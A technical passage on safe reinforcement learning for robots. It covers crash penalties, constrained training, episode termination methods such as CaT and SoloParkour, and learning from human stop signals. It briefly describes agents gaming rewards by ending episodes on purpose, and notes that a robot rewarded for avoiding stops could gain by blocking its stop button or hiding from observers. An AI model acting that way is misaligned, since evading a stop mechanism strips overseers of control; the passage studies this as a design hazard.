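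*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to check afterwards whether a chosen penalty was large enough, for aircraft that switch between an experimental controller and a trusted backup. The method modifies the rewards so that an optimal policy with a return of zero or more is guaranteed to be safe, and to be the best safe policy under the original rewards. In most of the simulated scenarios, it used the experimental controller more than existing switching rules did. The guarantee applies only to an optimal policy, though, and a neural network trained for a limited time may not learn one.

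### The Minmax penalty and a four-state test

Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow for random motion. They consider undiscounted tasks that end in either a safe goal or an unsafe terminal state, and they call a policy safe if no other policy is less likely to end in an unsafe state. Their penalty depends on two properties of the environment.

The *diameter* $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The *controllability* measures how much the choice of policy matters. For any two policies, find the state from which their chances of reaching a safe goal differ most. The controllability, written here as $K$, is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies:

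$$K = \min_{\pi_1 \neq \pi_2}\ \max_s\ \bigl|P_s^{\pi_1}(\text{safe}) - P_s^{\pi_2}(\text{safe})\bigr|$$

It is 1 in a deterministic task and falls towards 0 as chance takes over. The reward for entering an unsafe state, which they call the Minmax penalty, is then

$$R_{\text{Minmax}} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}\right\}$$

The formula has the same form as the break-even penalty for the cart, which was the time saved divided by the crash probability. Here, $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$ is the most a policy could gain by taking a risk, and $K$ is the smallest difference in risk that the penalty has to outweigh.

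According to a theorem in the 2023 version of the paper, every optimal policy is safe if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below $R_{\text{Minmax}}$, and unsafe if it is above. The paper's example, a chain of four states, is small enough to test both claims by hand.

The robot begins in a start state, with an unsafe state on one side and a halfway state on the other. The goal is beyond the halfway state. Every move earns a reward of $-1$, except that entering the unsafe state earns a reward $x$ chosen by the designer. From the start, action 1 leads to the halfway state with probability $1-p$ and to the unsafe state with probability $p$. Action 2 reverses these probabilities. From the halfway state, either action reaches the goal with probability $1-p$ and otherwise leaves the robot where it is.

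When $p = 0$, the robot can go to the goal for a return of −2 or straight into the unsafe state for a return of $x$. If $x = -1$, the optimal policy is to enter the unsafe state, because that ends the run one move sooner. Going to the goal becomes optimal once $x$ is below −2. The formula gives the same threshold, since the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1, which makes $R_{\text{Minmax}} = -2$.

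When $p$ is above zero, the robot may have to try several times to leave the halfway state, at an average cost of $1/(1-p)$. Reaching the goal by way of that state is therefore worth $-1 - 1/(1-p)$ in total. As long as $p$ is less than one half, action 1 is the safer choice, and it is optimal when

$$x < -1 - \frac{1}{1-p}$$

The diameter is still 2, and the controllability is $1-2p$, so the formula gives $-2/(1-2p)$. The two quickly move apart:

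| Probability $p$ | Exact threshold for $x$ | Minmax formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | −2.11 | −2.5 |
| 0.25 | −2.33 | −4 |
| 0.4 | −2.67 | −10 |

The claim about rewards below the formula's value holds in every row, because the formula's penalty is always at least as severe as the exact threshold. The claim about rewards above that value fails as soon as there is any randomness. With $p = 0.1$ and $x = -2.3$, which is above the formula's −2.5, action 1 is worth about −2.13 and action 2 about −2.28, so the optimal policy is still the safe one. The formula gives a larger penalty than necessary because it combines the largest possible gain with the smallest possible difference in risk. In this chain, as $p$ approaches one half, the two actions become more alike in both gain and risk, so the penalty needed to make the safe action optimal barely changes.

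The researchers have since changed the claim. A conference poster, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that leads to safe optimal policies and uses the diameter and controllability only to bound it from below and above. It also states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), puts the practical algorithm first, and its abstract does not claim an exact bound.

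That algorithm needs neither the diameter nor the controllability. During training it records the lowest and highest values the value function has assigned to any state, and it uses the lowest minus the highest as the penalty. For example, if the estimates have ranged from −0.8 to 0.9, entering an unsafe state gives a reward of −1.7. This difference replaces $(R_{\min}-R_{\max})D$, and the algorithm treats the controllability as 1, which is correct in a deterministic environment. If the robot often enters unsafe states, the penalties lower the value estimates, which widens the range and increases the penalty. The method adds no settings to tune and works with any learning algorithm that estimates values.

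Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tried this on a small grid with a lava square, a wall and a goal. The robot received +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and random actions replaced a quarter of its commands. For comparison, they also trained robots with fixed penalties between 0 and 5. Small penalties led to policies that often ended in the lava, and large ones took longer to train. The learned penalty balanced safety and training time well. As the share of random actions rose from zero to a half, the learned penalty also rose, staying between roughly 1.25 and 2.75. The failure rate rose too, which no penalty could have prevented because the robot started next to the lava.

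### Letting training set the penalty

A designer can also state how much danger is acceptable and leave the penalty to the training procedure. The constrained problem has two separate totals for each policy $\pi$: the expected return $J_r(\pi)$ and the expected safety cost $J_c(\pi)$, such as the number of steps spent inside hazards. The task is to

$$\text{maximise } J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

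where $d$ is the limit. The usual way to solve it is to combine both totals into one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is a collision penalty, charged for each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy under the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\}$$

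with a small step size $\eta$. If the robot exceeds the limit, the penalty rises, and if it stays below, the penalty falls. *Statewise Constrained Policy Optimization* describes such Lagrangian methods as using adaptive penalty coefficients.

In the example of the cart with two routes, the short route is worth 13.15 without a crash penalty and the long one 8. The short route leads to a crash on 5% of trips and the long one never does, so the two are worth the same at a penalty of 103. Suppose the designer specifies only a limit of one crash per hundred trips. The multiplier rises while it is below 103, because the cart takes the short route and exceeds the limit. It falls when it is above 103, because the cart takes the long route. It therefore settles around 103.

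The best solution under this limit is to take the short route on a random fifth of trips, which gives a crash rate of exactly 1% and an average return of 9.03. But at a penalty of 103 the two routes are equally good, so the average penalised reward is the same whether the cart takes the short one on 0%, 20% or 100% of trips. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy may end up with a cart that never crashes or one that crashes five times as often as allowed.

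Massiani and colleagues prove the general point with an even smaller example. A controller can stay for a reward of 0, or fail for a reward of 1 followed by a penalty. They allow a discounted risk of at most 0.01, and with a discount factor of 0.1, the best controller within that limit fails with probability 0.1. Always failing is optimal if the penalty is below 10, and staying is optimal if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of failure from 0 to 1 gives the same return. They conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow a small risk of failure.

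The two approaches differ in their goals as much as in their methods. A penalty above the Minmax level minimises the chance of a crash, regardless of how much time that takes. A factory that accepts one minor bump per thousand trips in exchange for faster deliveries needs a limit on collisions, while a robot that might injure someone may need the lowest risk it can achieve. If the limit is zero and a completely safe policy exists, the two approaches agree, because every penalty above Massiani and colleagues' threshold then solves the constrained problem. If every route has some risk, a limit of zero cannot be met and the multiplier keeps rising throughout training.

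### The Safety Gym comparison

Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei introduced Safety Gym in 2019 and used it to compare ordinary training with constrained methods. The ordinary methods included Trust Region Policy Optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. The constrained methods included Lagrangian versions of the ordinary ones and Constrained Policy Optimisation (CPO). At each update, CPO looks for the small policy change that increases the reward most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. It doesn't use a slowly changing multiplier, as the Lagrangian versions do.

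Later accounts of the results differ on how well CPO did. According to Massiani and colleagues, penalty methods outperformed CPO and found policies that did useful work while meeting the constraints. Nangue Tasse and colleagues cite the same benchmark for the total cost accumulated over training, which was lowest for CPO, somewhat higher for Lagrangian TRPO and much higher for plain TRPO. A low total over training does not prove that the finished policy meets its limit, so both measures matter when choosing between the methods.

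The usual limit in this benchmark is a cost of 25 per episode. If each step inside a hazard adds 1 to the cost, the robot may spend 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards and still pass. The 2024 poster criticises this convention, arguing that methods tuned to such a generous limit generally fail when the aim is to avoid unsafe states altogether.

To test that aim, Nangue Tasse and colleagues made PointGoal1 harder by ending the episode with a reward of −1 after any collision. They set the cost limit of the constrained methods to 0, the best setting they found, and trained each method ten times. TRPO, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO all reached similarly high returns but still crashed often. Their episodes were short, which suggests the robots took risky direct paths and collected reward quickly before colliding. TRPO with the learned Minmax penalty crashed far less often. Its returns were lower, partly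 because the reward for moving towards the goal favours direct paths.

In a simpler environment with one large pillar between the robot and the goal, the researchers replaced 0%, 25% or 50% of the robot's commands with random ones. This had little effect on the failure rate or the return, so the learned penalty was robust to noise there. However, the layout was easy, and they trained each version only five times.

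The result on the harder PointGoal1 task favours the Minmax penalty, but the researchers designed that version, and it fits the assumptions of their theory. They also ran the original version, in which the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on, and the penalty applies at every step inside the hazard. The robot still had a lower safety cost than under the other methods, but it struggled to earn reward. The constrained methods had a safety cost limit of 25, which allowed some contact with hazards. Whether a low safety cost counts as success when the robot seldom reaches its goal depends on what the designer asked for.

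### When a large penalty stops the robot from learning

Theorems about penalties describe the optimal policy, but a robot has to find that policy by trial and error, and a large penalty can slow its learning. Suppose that, in the cart example, the short route leads to a crash only once in 10,000 trips and the penalty is 1,000. The short route is still much better, with a value of about 13.9 compared with 8. Suppose also that the cart learns one table entry for each route, with a learning rate of 0.1, and that its current estimate for the short route is 14. One crash lowers that estimate to about −88. It then takes 27 successful trips to bring the estimate back above 8, and the cart will make those trips only through random exploration, because the long route now has the higher estimate. With a penalty of 150, ten successful trips would be enough.

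A neural network can spread the damage further, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) shows this in a grid where entering water is a failure and brings a penalty. Early failures led a standard deep Q-network, which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network, to overestimate the risk of every state. It assigned low values everywhere and settled on an overcautious policy. A second deep Q-network also received the true safety level of each state. It learned low values for the risky states and high values for the safe ones, explored efficiently and reached the optimal policy.

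This failure is often called freezing. The robot learns to do very little because moving leads to penalties. A cost limit alone doesn't reveal the problem, since a robot that stands still never hits anything.

Very large penalties also cause numerical problems. If some states are worth −1,000 and two good routes differ in value by 5, a 1% error in the large values is 10, twice the difference between the routes. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though larger ones are harmless in their theory, and they mention methods that start with a small penalty and raise it step by step. Lagrangian training can do this, and so does the Minmax algorithm, which starts from an estimate of zero and raises the penalty as the range of values widens.

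Another remedy is to train the robot on its task before adding the penalty. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different method, but trains two penalised policies for comparison. Their penalties for leaving the safe region are 1 and 1,000, which indicates how little agreement there is on the right value. For a quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers, the researchers started the penalised training from a policy that could already follow the flight path, to avoid poor exploration at the start and keep the comparison fair.

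A single penalty also treats all accidents alike. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that their policies are very averse to risk and that breaking a vase should count for less than hitting a baby. They suggest scaling the Minmax penalty by how serious the harm is, which would let the robot pass closer to minor hazards. The designer would then have to choose the weights by hand, which is the kind of choice the method was meant to avoid. In a constrained problem, the designer can instead set a separate limit for each kind of accident.

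### Results from 2025 and 2026

One weakness of an adjustable penalty is that the multiplier reacts only after the robot has broken the limit. Early in training, when the policy has no information about where the limits lie, this can cause many violations and large swings in behaviour. Newer methods try to correct this and other weaknesses. *SafeMPO* (Mattick et al., 2026) reports a method that first solves a simplified problem whose solutions are guaranteed to move towards the set of policies that satisfy the constraints, then trains a neural network to copy that solution. Even the simplest version matched or outperformed carefully tuned constrained methods in difficult test environments, and training was more stable early on.

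Training on recorded data avoids violations during training, because the robot doesn't have to move. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the limit on total cost and sets two optimisers against each other. One improves the policy, and the other adjusts the weight on safety to expose any violation. The method reliably enforced the constraints on DSRL, a benchmark for learning safe behaviour from fixed datasets. Its theoretical guarantee requires the offline learning algorithm it uses to be nearly optimal, which is a strong assumption for a robot whose recordings contain few close calls.

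*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, a method for robots that must learn on real hardware. The robot starts with a policy that is safe but cautious and inefficient, obtained from recorded data or a simulator. It explores where its predictive models suggest it could do better, and returns to the cautious policy when a pessimistic prediction shows danger. The paper proves that SOOPER stays safe throughout learning and converges to an optimal policy, and reports that it outperformed earlier methods on safety benchmarks and worked on physical hardware. The proof depends on having a safe policy to begin with. For a slow cart, that could be as simple as braking whenever something is near, but a walking robot cannot always stop safely mid-step.

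## Ending the episode when a limit is broken

A robot can also learn to respect a limit if training ends the episode, or cancels part of the reward still to come, whenever the robot breaks that limit. *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to train Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motors should not apply more than 3 newton-metres of torque. Whether ending the episode deters the robot depends on whether the rewards it loses are positive or negative.

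### The hidden reward in an ending

Because a terminal state has a value of zero, the robot learns to avoid ending the episode if every step gives a positive reward, and learns to end it if every step gives a negative reward, since that stops the penalties.

Suppose a cart loses 1 point per step, is 40 steps from its goal, and loses 25 points for a crash, which ends the episode. Without discounting, finishing the trip gives a return of −40 and crashing at once gives −25, so the optimal policy is to crash. The robot in the four-by-three grid took the bad exit for the same reason. A reward of 20 for arriving raises the return from finishing to −20, which makes finishing the better choice from 40 steps away, but a cart 46 steps away would still do better by crashing.

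Adding a constant to every reward can reverse the choice. If the designer adds 2, the forty steps earn 40 in total and the crash is worth −23. The constant matters here because the cart stops collecting it after a crash. In a task that never ends, it would not change which policy is best.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a general result for idealised agents that no real computer could run. In their model, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next can add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability of death, meaning that the agent observes nothing more. They show that such an agent behaves exactly as if death led to a state with a reward of zero forever, even though the model doesn't specify that reward.

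An action that leads to certain death has a value of zero. If no reward is negative, any action with a nonzero value must have a positive value, so the agent prefers it to death. If all rewards are negative, every action that keeps the agent alive has a value below zero, so the agent chooses death. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore makes death the best outcome instead of the worst.

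Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, because an agent that became capable enough would shut itself down. They concede that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk. For a robot, the quickest way to end the episode may be a collision. The two theorems cover only deaths that are certain and immediate, so a robot that faces a 5% chance of a crash still needs a calculation like the one for the two factory routes.

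### Endings in imitation learning

The same bias can arise when nobody writes a reward by hand. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from an expert rather than the robot. The robot receives a higher reward for actions with a higher $D$. Common choices for this reward are $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and $\log D$, which is always negative.

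*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tests in which the agent can alternate between two ordinary states until time runs out, or move to a terminal state. In EarlyTerm+ every step earns +1, so the agent should stay as long as possible. In EarlyTerm− every step earns −1, so it should leave at once. Two of three GAIL implementations matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random actions in EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded in EarlyTerm− and failed in EarlyTerm+. All three had demonstrations from an optimal expert, so a good score on only one of the tests is weak evidence that an algorithm is imitating the expert.

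Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, work out how strong the pull can be. Consider a robot one step from its goal, with an ideal discriminator that gives $R$ for an expert action and 0 for any other. Finishing earns $R$ and ends the episode. If the robot instead alternates between a wrong action and an expert one, it earns nothing, then $R$, then nothing again, for a total of

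$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,R$$

This exceeds $R$ whenever the discount factor is above 0.618. At 0.99 it is about 50 times $R$, so the robot learns to wait just short of its goal.

In simple mazes where the goal was the only exit, robots trained with negative rewards learned to reach it even when Jena and colleagues fixed the discriminator at 0.5, which removes all information about the expert. The constant penalty per step was enough to make them seek the exit, so success in these mazes was misleading. When the wrong door or a patch of lava also ended the episode, robots trained with negative rewards settled on poor policies.

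Discriminator-Actor-Critic, an existing correction, learns a reward for the terminal state instead of assuming it is zero. It also learned poor policies in those mazes, because it assigns the same learned value to every ending, whether the agent reaches the goal or the lava. Jena and colleagues propose the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative, and report significantly better results in mazes with several endings, though they ran only three random seeds per method.

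### When the clock runs out

A time limit must not count as a terminal state, because setting the value of future rewards to zero is then wrong whether the rewards are positive or negative. This mistake led the one-legged Hopper to throw itself forward at the deadline. It also makes value estimates less accurate for robots that never learn such a trick.

Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so walking indefinitely is worth 100. If the algorithm handles the time limit correctly, the last step's target value is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. If it treats the limit as terminal, the target is 1. Unless the policy receives the remaining time as an input, the network is trained on both targets for the same posture, and later updates spread the low one to earlier states.

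With a step penalty, the error makes doing nothing look better than it is. A cart stuck in a corner loses 100 if it stays there forever, but only 9.6 if the episode ends in ten steps and nothing counts afterwards. Driving to a station 15 moves away loses 14, so waiting for the reset looks better when the limit is near.

In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) measured both this error and its opposite. He trained simulated robots with two algorithms, one based on Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which limits each policy update much as TRPO does, and the other based on soft actor-critic (SAC), which encourages some randomness in the actions. He also shifted the rewards so that they were always positive or always negative.

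In the MuJoCo physics simulator's version of Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target, episodes end only when time runs out, so the task isolates the time-limit error. Scores closer to zero are better. With positive rewards, the SAC-based algorithm scored −15.2 when it set the value at the end of the episode to zero and −6.1 when it estimated that value as usual. With negative rewards, setting the value to zero did slightly better, scoring −6.3 against −7.3.

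In the other task, a robot balances a double pendulum on a cart and the episode ends if the pendulum drops. Here the ending is real, and carrying on as usual is the mistake. The average returns in MuJoCo, over 12 training runs each, were:

| Value after an ending | PPO-based, positive rewards | PPO-based, negative rewards | SAC-based, positive rewards | SAC-based, negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
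| Zero | 5,501 | 35.6 | 8,662 | 35.5 |
| Estimated as usual | 1,031 | 61.2 | 9,357 | 6,443 |
| Deliberately low | 8,003 | 6,020 | 9,358 | 8,132 |

The original reward is at most about 10 per step, so a return of 35 means the pendulum dropped after roughly four steps. Both algorithms had learned to fail as fast as possible. Kobayashi says that shifting the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged in theory, but that holds only if the shift also applies after the episode ends, which the zero rule prevents.

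### A deliberately low terminal value

The last row of the table shows Kobayashi's remedy. When an episode ends, the algorithm subtracts a non-negative correction from the ordinary target $r + \gamma V(s')$. The correction grows with the gap between the estimated values of the last two states, and with the gap between the current value and $r/(1-\gamma)$, the value of receiving the latest reward forever. For a discount factor of 0.99 and the setting he used in his tests, the correction is about 0.124 times the sum of the gaps, with the discount factor applied to some of the terms.

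Suppose a robot with a step reward of −1 breaks a limit while moving from a state worth −40 to one with an estimated value of −60. The gaps of 20 and 60 give a correction of about 9.9, so the target for the last step is $-1 - 59.4 - 9.9 = -70.3$. The zero rule would have set the target to −1, the best value anywhere in the task.

Once the robot settles into a steady state, both gaps shrink to zero, and so does the correction. If a time limit ends the episode in such a state, the effect is almost the same as that of a truncation. This is useful when the software does not report the two separately, although Kobayashi also suggests leaving time limits out of the correction.

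He tested the method on a physical robot made of five actuators in a chain, hanging from a bar. The task was to swing as widely as possible with all the joints moving together. An episode ended as a failure if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. Because every reward was negative, a terminal value of zero led the robot to learn to exceed the current limit as quickly as it could. With ordinary value estimates it kept failing, because the reward did not depend on current. The robot learned to swing as intended only with the low terminal value.

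The correction is a heuristic, and Kobayashi ran three trials per method. In a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, the SAC-based version scored 66 with the correction and 135 without it, perhaps because the corrected version explored too much. Still, an underestimate is the safer error for a designer who can't be sure whether the rewards will be positive or negative, because at worst the robot keeps looking for something better than a success it has already found.

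### How CaT grades a violation

Ending an episode at the first violation works when there are only one or two limits. Solo-12 has more than 60, covering the torque, speed and acceleration of its 12 joints, the force on each foot, collisions of the knees or body, and the style of the walk. An untrained robot always breaks at least one. If every violation ended the episode, the robot would never collect any reward and would have nothing to learn from.

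CaT turns each limit into a function $c_i$ that is positive only when the robot breaks the limit. For the torque $\tau_k$ on joint $k$ it is

$$c_{\text{torque},k} = |\tau_k| - 3$$

A torque of 3.6 newton-metres therefore gives a violation of 0.6. The aim is to keep the probability of a violation small at every step. Most constrained methods instead give the robot a budget for total cost, such as the 25 steps in hazards that Safety Gym allowed. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the per-step simplification covers only special cases of the constrained problem, but describes it as sufficient for most robot control.

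The method then computes a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the probability that future reward ends at this step:

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the size of the violation, or zero if there is none, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running estimate of the largest recent violation of that limit. "Clip" keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. The designer sets $p_i^{\max}$, the highest probability that violating the limit will end the episode.

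Suppose the torque violation is 0.6, its running maximum is 2 and its $p^{\max}$ is 0.25. The torque limit gives $0.25 \times 0.6/2 = 0.075$. At the same moment, a foot hits the ground with 55 newtons, 5 more than allowed. This violation has a running maximum of 50 and a $p^{\max}$ of 1, so the force limit gives $1 \times 5/50 = 0.1$. CaT uses the larger figure, so $\delta = 0.1$.

The algorithm doesn't draw lots and stop the robot. It multiplies everything from this step onwards by the chance of continuing, so the learning target becomes

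$$(1-\delta)\,\bigl[r + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

The simulation keeps running, and the robot can learn to recover because a smaller violation reduces its return by less. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that breaks no limits has a return of 100. One violation with $\delta = 0.1$ reduces this by a tenth. A robot that stays in violation at that level loses another tenth at every step, so its return falls to about 8.3.

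The paper's formulas and algorithm listing scale rewards by $1-\delta$ and use $\delta$ in place of the 0 or 1 that normally marks whether an episode has ended in the software. One sentence in the text instead describes multiplying the rewards by $\delta$, which would reward the robot only while it was breaking a limit. The formulas are therefore the ones to follow when implementing this.

#### Hard limits, soft limits and the running maximum

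Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p^{\max}$ to 1 throughout training for hard limits, which cover collisions of the knees or body and the force on the feet. For all other limits, they raise it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore at first and is restricted more later. Breaking a hard limit does not always end the future reward completely. A knee collision does, because it either happens or doesn't, but the 5 excess newtons in the example gave a probability of only 0.1.

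The running maximum moves a little towards the largest violation in each new batch of experience. Early in training, the running maximum for a joint's excess torque may be 10 newton-metres, so an excess of 0.5 is 5% of the maximum and gives $\delta = 0.0125$ when $p^{\max}$ is 0.25. If the running maximum later falls to 1, the same excess gives $\delta = 0.125$. The robot therefore still has a strong incentive to reduce its violations as they become smaller.

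The scaling also makes limits with different units comparable. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which applies CaT to catching tumbling objects, gives this as a main reason for choosing the method. Without scaling, the limit with the largest raw numbers would dominate the maximum. The paper also notes that taking the maximum lets a designer add limits without retuning the others. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that a robot that breaks several limits at once loses no more reward than it would for the worst violation alone. Once one joint is far over its limit, smaller violations elsewhere therefore add no further penalty.

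CaT also needs rewards that are zero or positive. If the future is worth −40 and $\delta$ is 0.5, the scaled value is −20, so the robot gains by breaking a limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume non-negative rewards and note that the designer can make any reward with a known lower bound non-negative by adding a constant.

### Solo-12 in simulation and on real obstacles

Chane-Sane and colleagues first tested CaT on walking over flat ground in simulation. Training ran 4,096 robots in parallel and took about an hour on one graphics processor. The researchers compared CaT with N-P3O, a version of PPO that adds penalties for violations, and with two stricter versions of CaT. All figures are averages over four training runs.

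| Method | Total reward | Time with any joint over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Future reward ends at any violation | 0 | no walking |
| CaT with every limit hard | 0 | no walking |
| N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

The two zeros support graded endings, because with 60 limits, ending the episode at any violation left the robot nothing to learn from. The comparison with N-P3O is less conclusive. The researchers built the N-P3O version themselves, had to turn two style limits into rewards because it struggled to converge otherwise, and stopped training it after the same number of updates as CaT. They suspect that CaT learns faster, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

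They then ran policies on the real robot, which crossed stairs, a slope and a platform 24 cm high, about as high as its own body. An external motion-capture system told the robot where it was on a known course, so the test did not depend on its own sensors. In one version of CaT, following the commanded speed earned reward. In another, it was one more limit. A third version applied the style limits everywhere, while the first two switched them off on rough ground. Each cell gives the success rate, then the share of time over the torque limit:

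| Obstacle | Speed as reward | Speed as limit | Style limits always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100%, 0.08% | 97.5%, 0.5% | 50%, 2.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5%, 0.3% | 85%, 1.8% | 40%, 4.8% |
| Slope | 97.5%, 0.3% | 95%, 1.2% | 30%, 2.0% |
| Platform | 77.5%, 1.1% | 85%, 3.4% | 17.5%, 5.4% |
| Average | 79.4%, 0.5% | 90.6%, 1.7% | 34.4%, 3.7% |

When speed was a reward, the robot often failed to walk sideways onto the stairs, a mild form of the freezing that large penalties cause. Making speed a limit instead turned standing still into a violation, so the robot climbed more often, but it also spent more than three times as long above its torque limit.

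The third version shows that an extra limit can make a robot less safe. One style limit requires the body to stay level, which is impossible while climbing onto a platform. With the style limits, the robot failed more often and spent more time over its torque limit than in either of the other two versions. N-P3O was not tested on hardware, so the violation rates on real obstacles can't be compared with those of an outside method.

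### SoloParkour and the missing battery limit

In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) replaced the motion capture with a depth camera on the same robot. Simulating camera images is slow, so they trained in two stages. They first trained a policy with PPO and CaT on exact terrain data available only in simulation. They then trained the final policy on camera images, taking half of each training batch from recordings of the first policy and half from the final policy's own attempts.

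Reusing old recordings complicates CaT because the running maximum and $p^{\max}$ change during training, so a stored $\delta$ goes out of date. The researchers instead stored the size of each violation and recalculated $\delta$ whenever they reused a recording. They also took the square root of each violation, which makes the method less sensitive to extreme values. To keep the rewards positive, they added a bonus of 0.5 per step and raised any total below zero to zero.

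In simulation, the robot exceeded the torque limit checked on one joint less than 4% of the time on most levels, and exceeded the tilt limit less than 10% of the time. These rates count only runs in which it finished the level. When the researchers removed CaT from the second stage, the robot got further across the terrain but broke its limits far more often, even though half its data still came from a policy that stayed within them.

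The real robot is 26 cm tall. It climbed a 40 cm step in 85% of attempts, jumped a 35 cm gap in 70%, and crawled under a bar 20 cm above the ground in 100%. These figures come from two training runs, with ten attempts per obstacle for each run.

In the hardware tests, the policy stayed within the motors' limits but probably drew more current than the battery could supply. Chane-Sane and colleagues think this damaged the batteries over the course of the study. Neither the simulator nor the list of limits included battery current, and termination can teach a robot to stay within limits only for quantities that the designer measures.

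Later work has applied CaT to robots with arms. The lunar projects use it on legged robots that handle objects, and *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) combines it with motion priors, which steer training towards natural-looking movement.

### When a person ends the episode

CaT assumes that the designer can write every limit as a formula. A passenger who stops a self-driving car because the ride feels unpleasant may not be able to. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this case as a Termination Markov decision process, in which an observer adds up hidden costs during the drive and becomes more likely to stop it as they accumulate. At step $h$, the probability of a stop is

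$$\rho_h = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(b - \sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t\right)}$$

where $c_t$ is the hidden cost of each step and $b$ sets the observer's patience. With $b = 6$, the chance of a stop is 0.25% per step at first, 4.7% once the costs add up to 3, and 50% when they reach 6. Costs can be negative, so good driving can make up for earlier mistakes.

The robot sees only whether the observer stopped it, but every step without a stop is also informative. The learning method, TermPG, trains three networks to estimate the hidden costs and adds the accumulated estimate to the state. It uses the chance of not being stopped as the discount factor, so a stop reduces future reward much as it does in CaT. The robot uses the lowest of the three cost estimates, which makes it more likely to try unfamiliar situations.

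In a driving game, the car earned reward for overtaking. The road also contained coins that the simulated passenger disliked, but the reward did not reflect this. TermPG earned an average reward of 8.7, compared with 5.3 for an ordinary method and 5.9 for the same method with a fixed penalty each time the episode was ended early. A fixed penalty does not identify which of the preceding thirty decisions annoyed the passenger.

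For a second test, five people watched recorded drives and stopped them whenever they felt "continual discomfort". Tennenholtz and colleagues used 512 of these stops to train a model of a human passenger, which took the place of a live passenger in the game. TermPG scored 8.3, compared with 4.9 for the ordinary method and 7.4 for the ordinary method with a penalty. Subtracting the estimated costs from the reward as well raised TermPG's score to 11.8. Tennenholtz and colleagues play down this gain of 3.5, but it is larger than TermPG's 0.9 lead over the ordinary method with a penalty.

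The costs are hard to learn if the observer stops the robot almost immediately or hardly ever, because one more mistake then barely changes the probability of a stop. The researchers also warn that the robot may pick up the observers' biases. A robot trained this way gets more reward by avoiding stops. In the game, it can avoid them only by changing lanes at better moments, but a robot that could block its stop button or stay out of sight would gain just as much by doing so.

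### Crashes of different severity

Ending the episode can remove only the reward that the robot still expects. If that reward is 100, the penalty is at most 100, whether the robot scrapes a panel or injures a person. CaT can rank limits roughly through $p^{\max}$, but breaking a hard limit already removes all the expected reward, so the penalty cannot be raised further for more serious harm.

Suppose a shortcut saves a robot 3 points but carries a 2% risk of injuring someone, which would end the episode and forfeit 100 points. The expected loss is 2 points, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. Ruling it out requires an injury to lose the robot more than 150 points, so the designer must add an explicit penalty of more than 50. Designers therefore often end the episode as a basic deterrent and add separate penalties for the worst outcomes.

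CaT also ends episodes only during training. On the real obstacles, Solo-12's more cautious policy still exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, and nothing in the method would have cut the motors when it did. Some systems do stop the real machine, such as the self-improving robot system ENPIRE, which ends episodes at its safety limits. This requires a check outside the policy, as a safety filter does.

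## Eight robot arms in one factory cell

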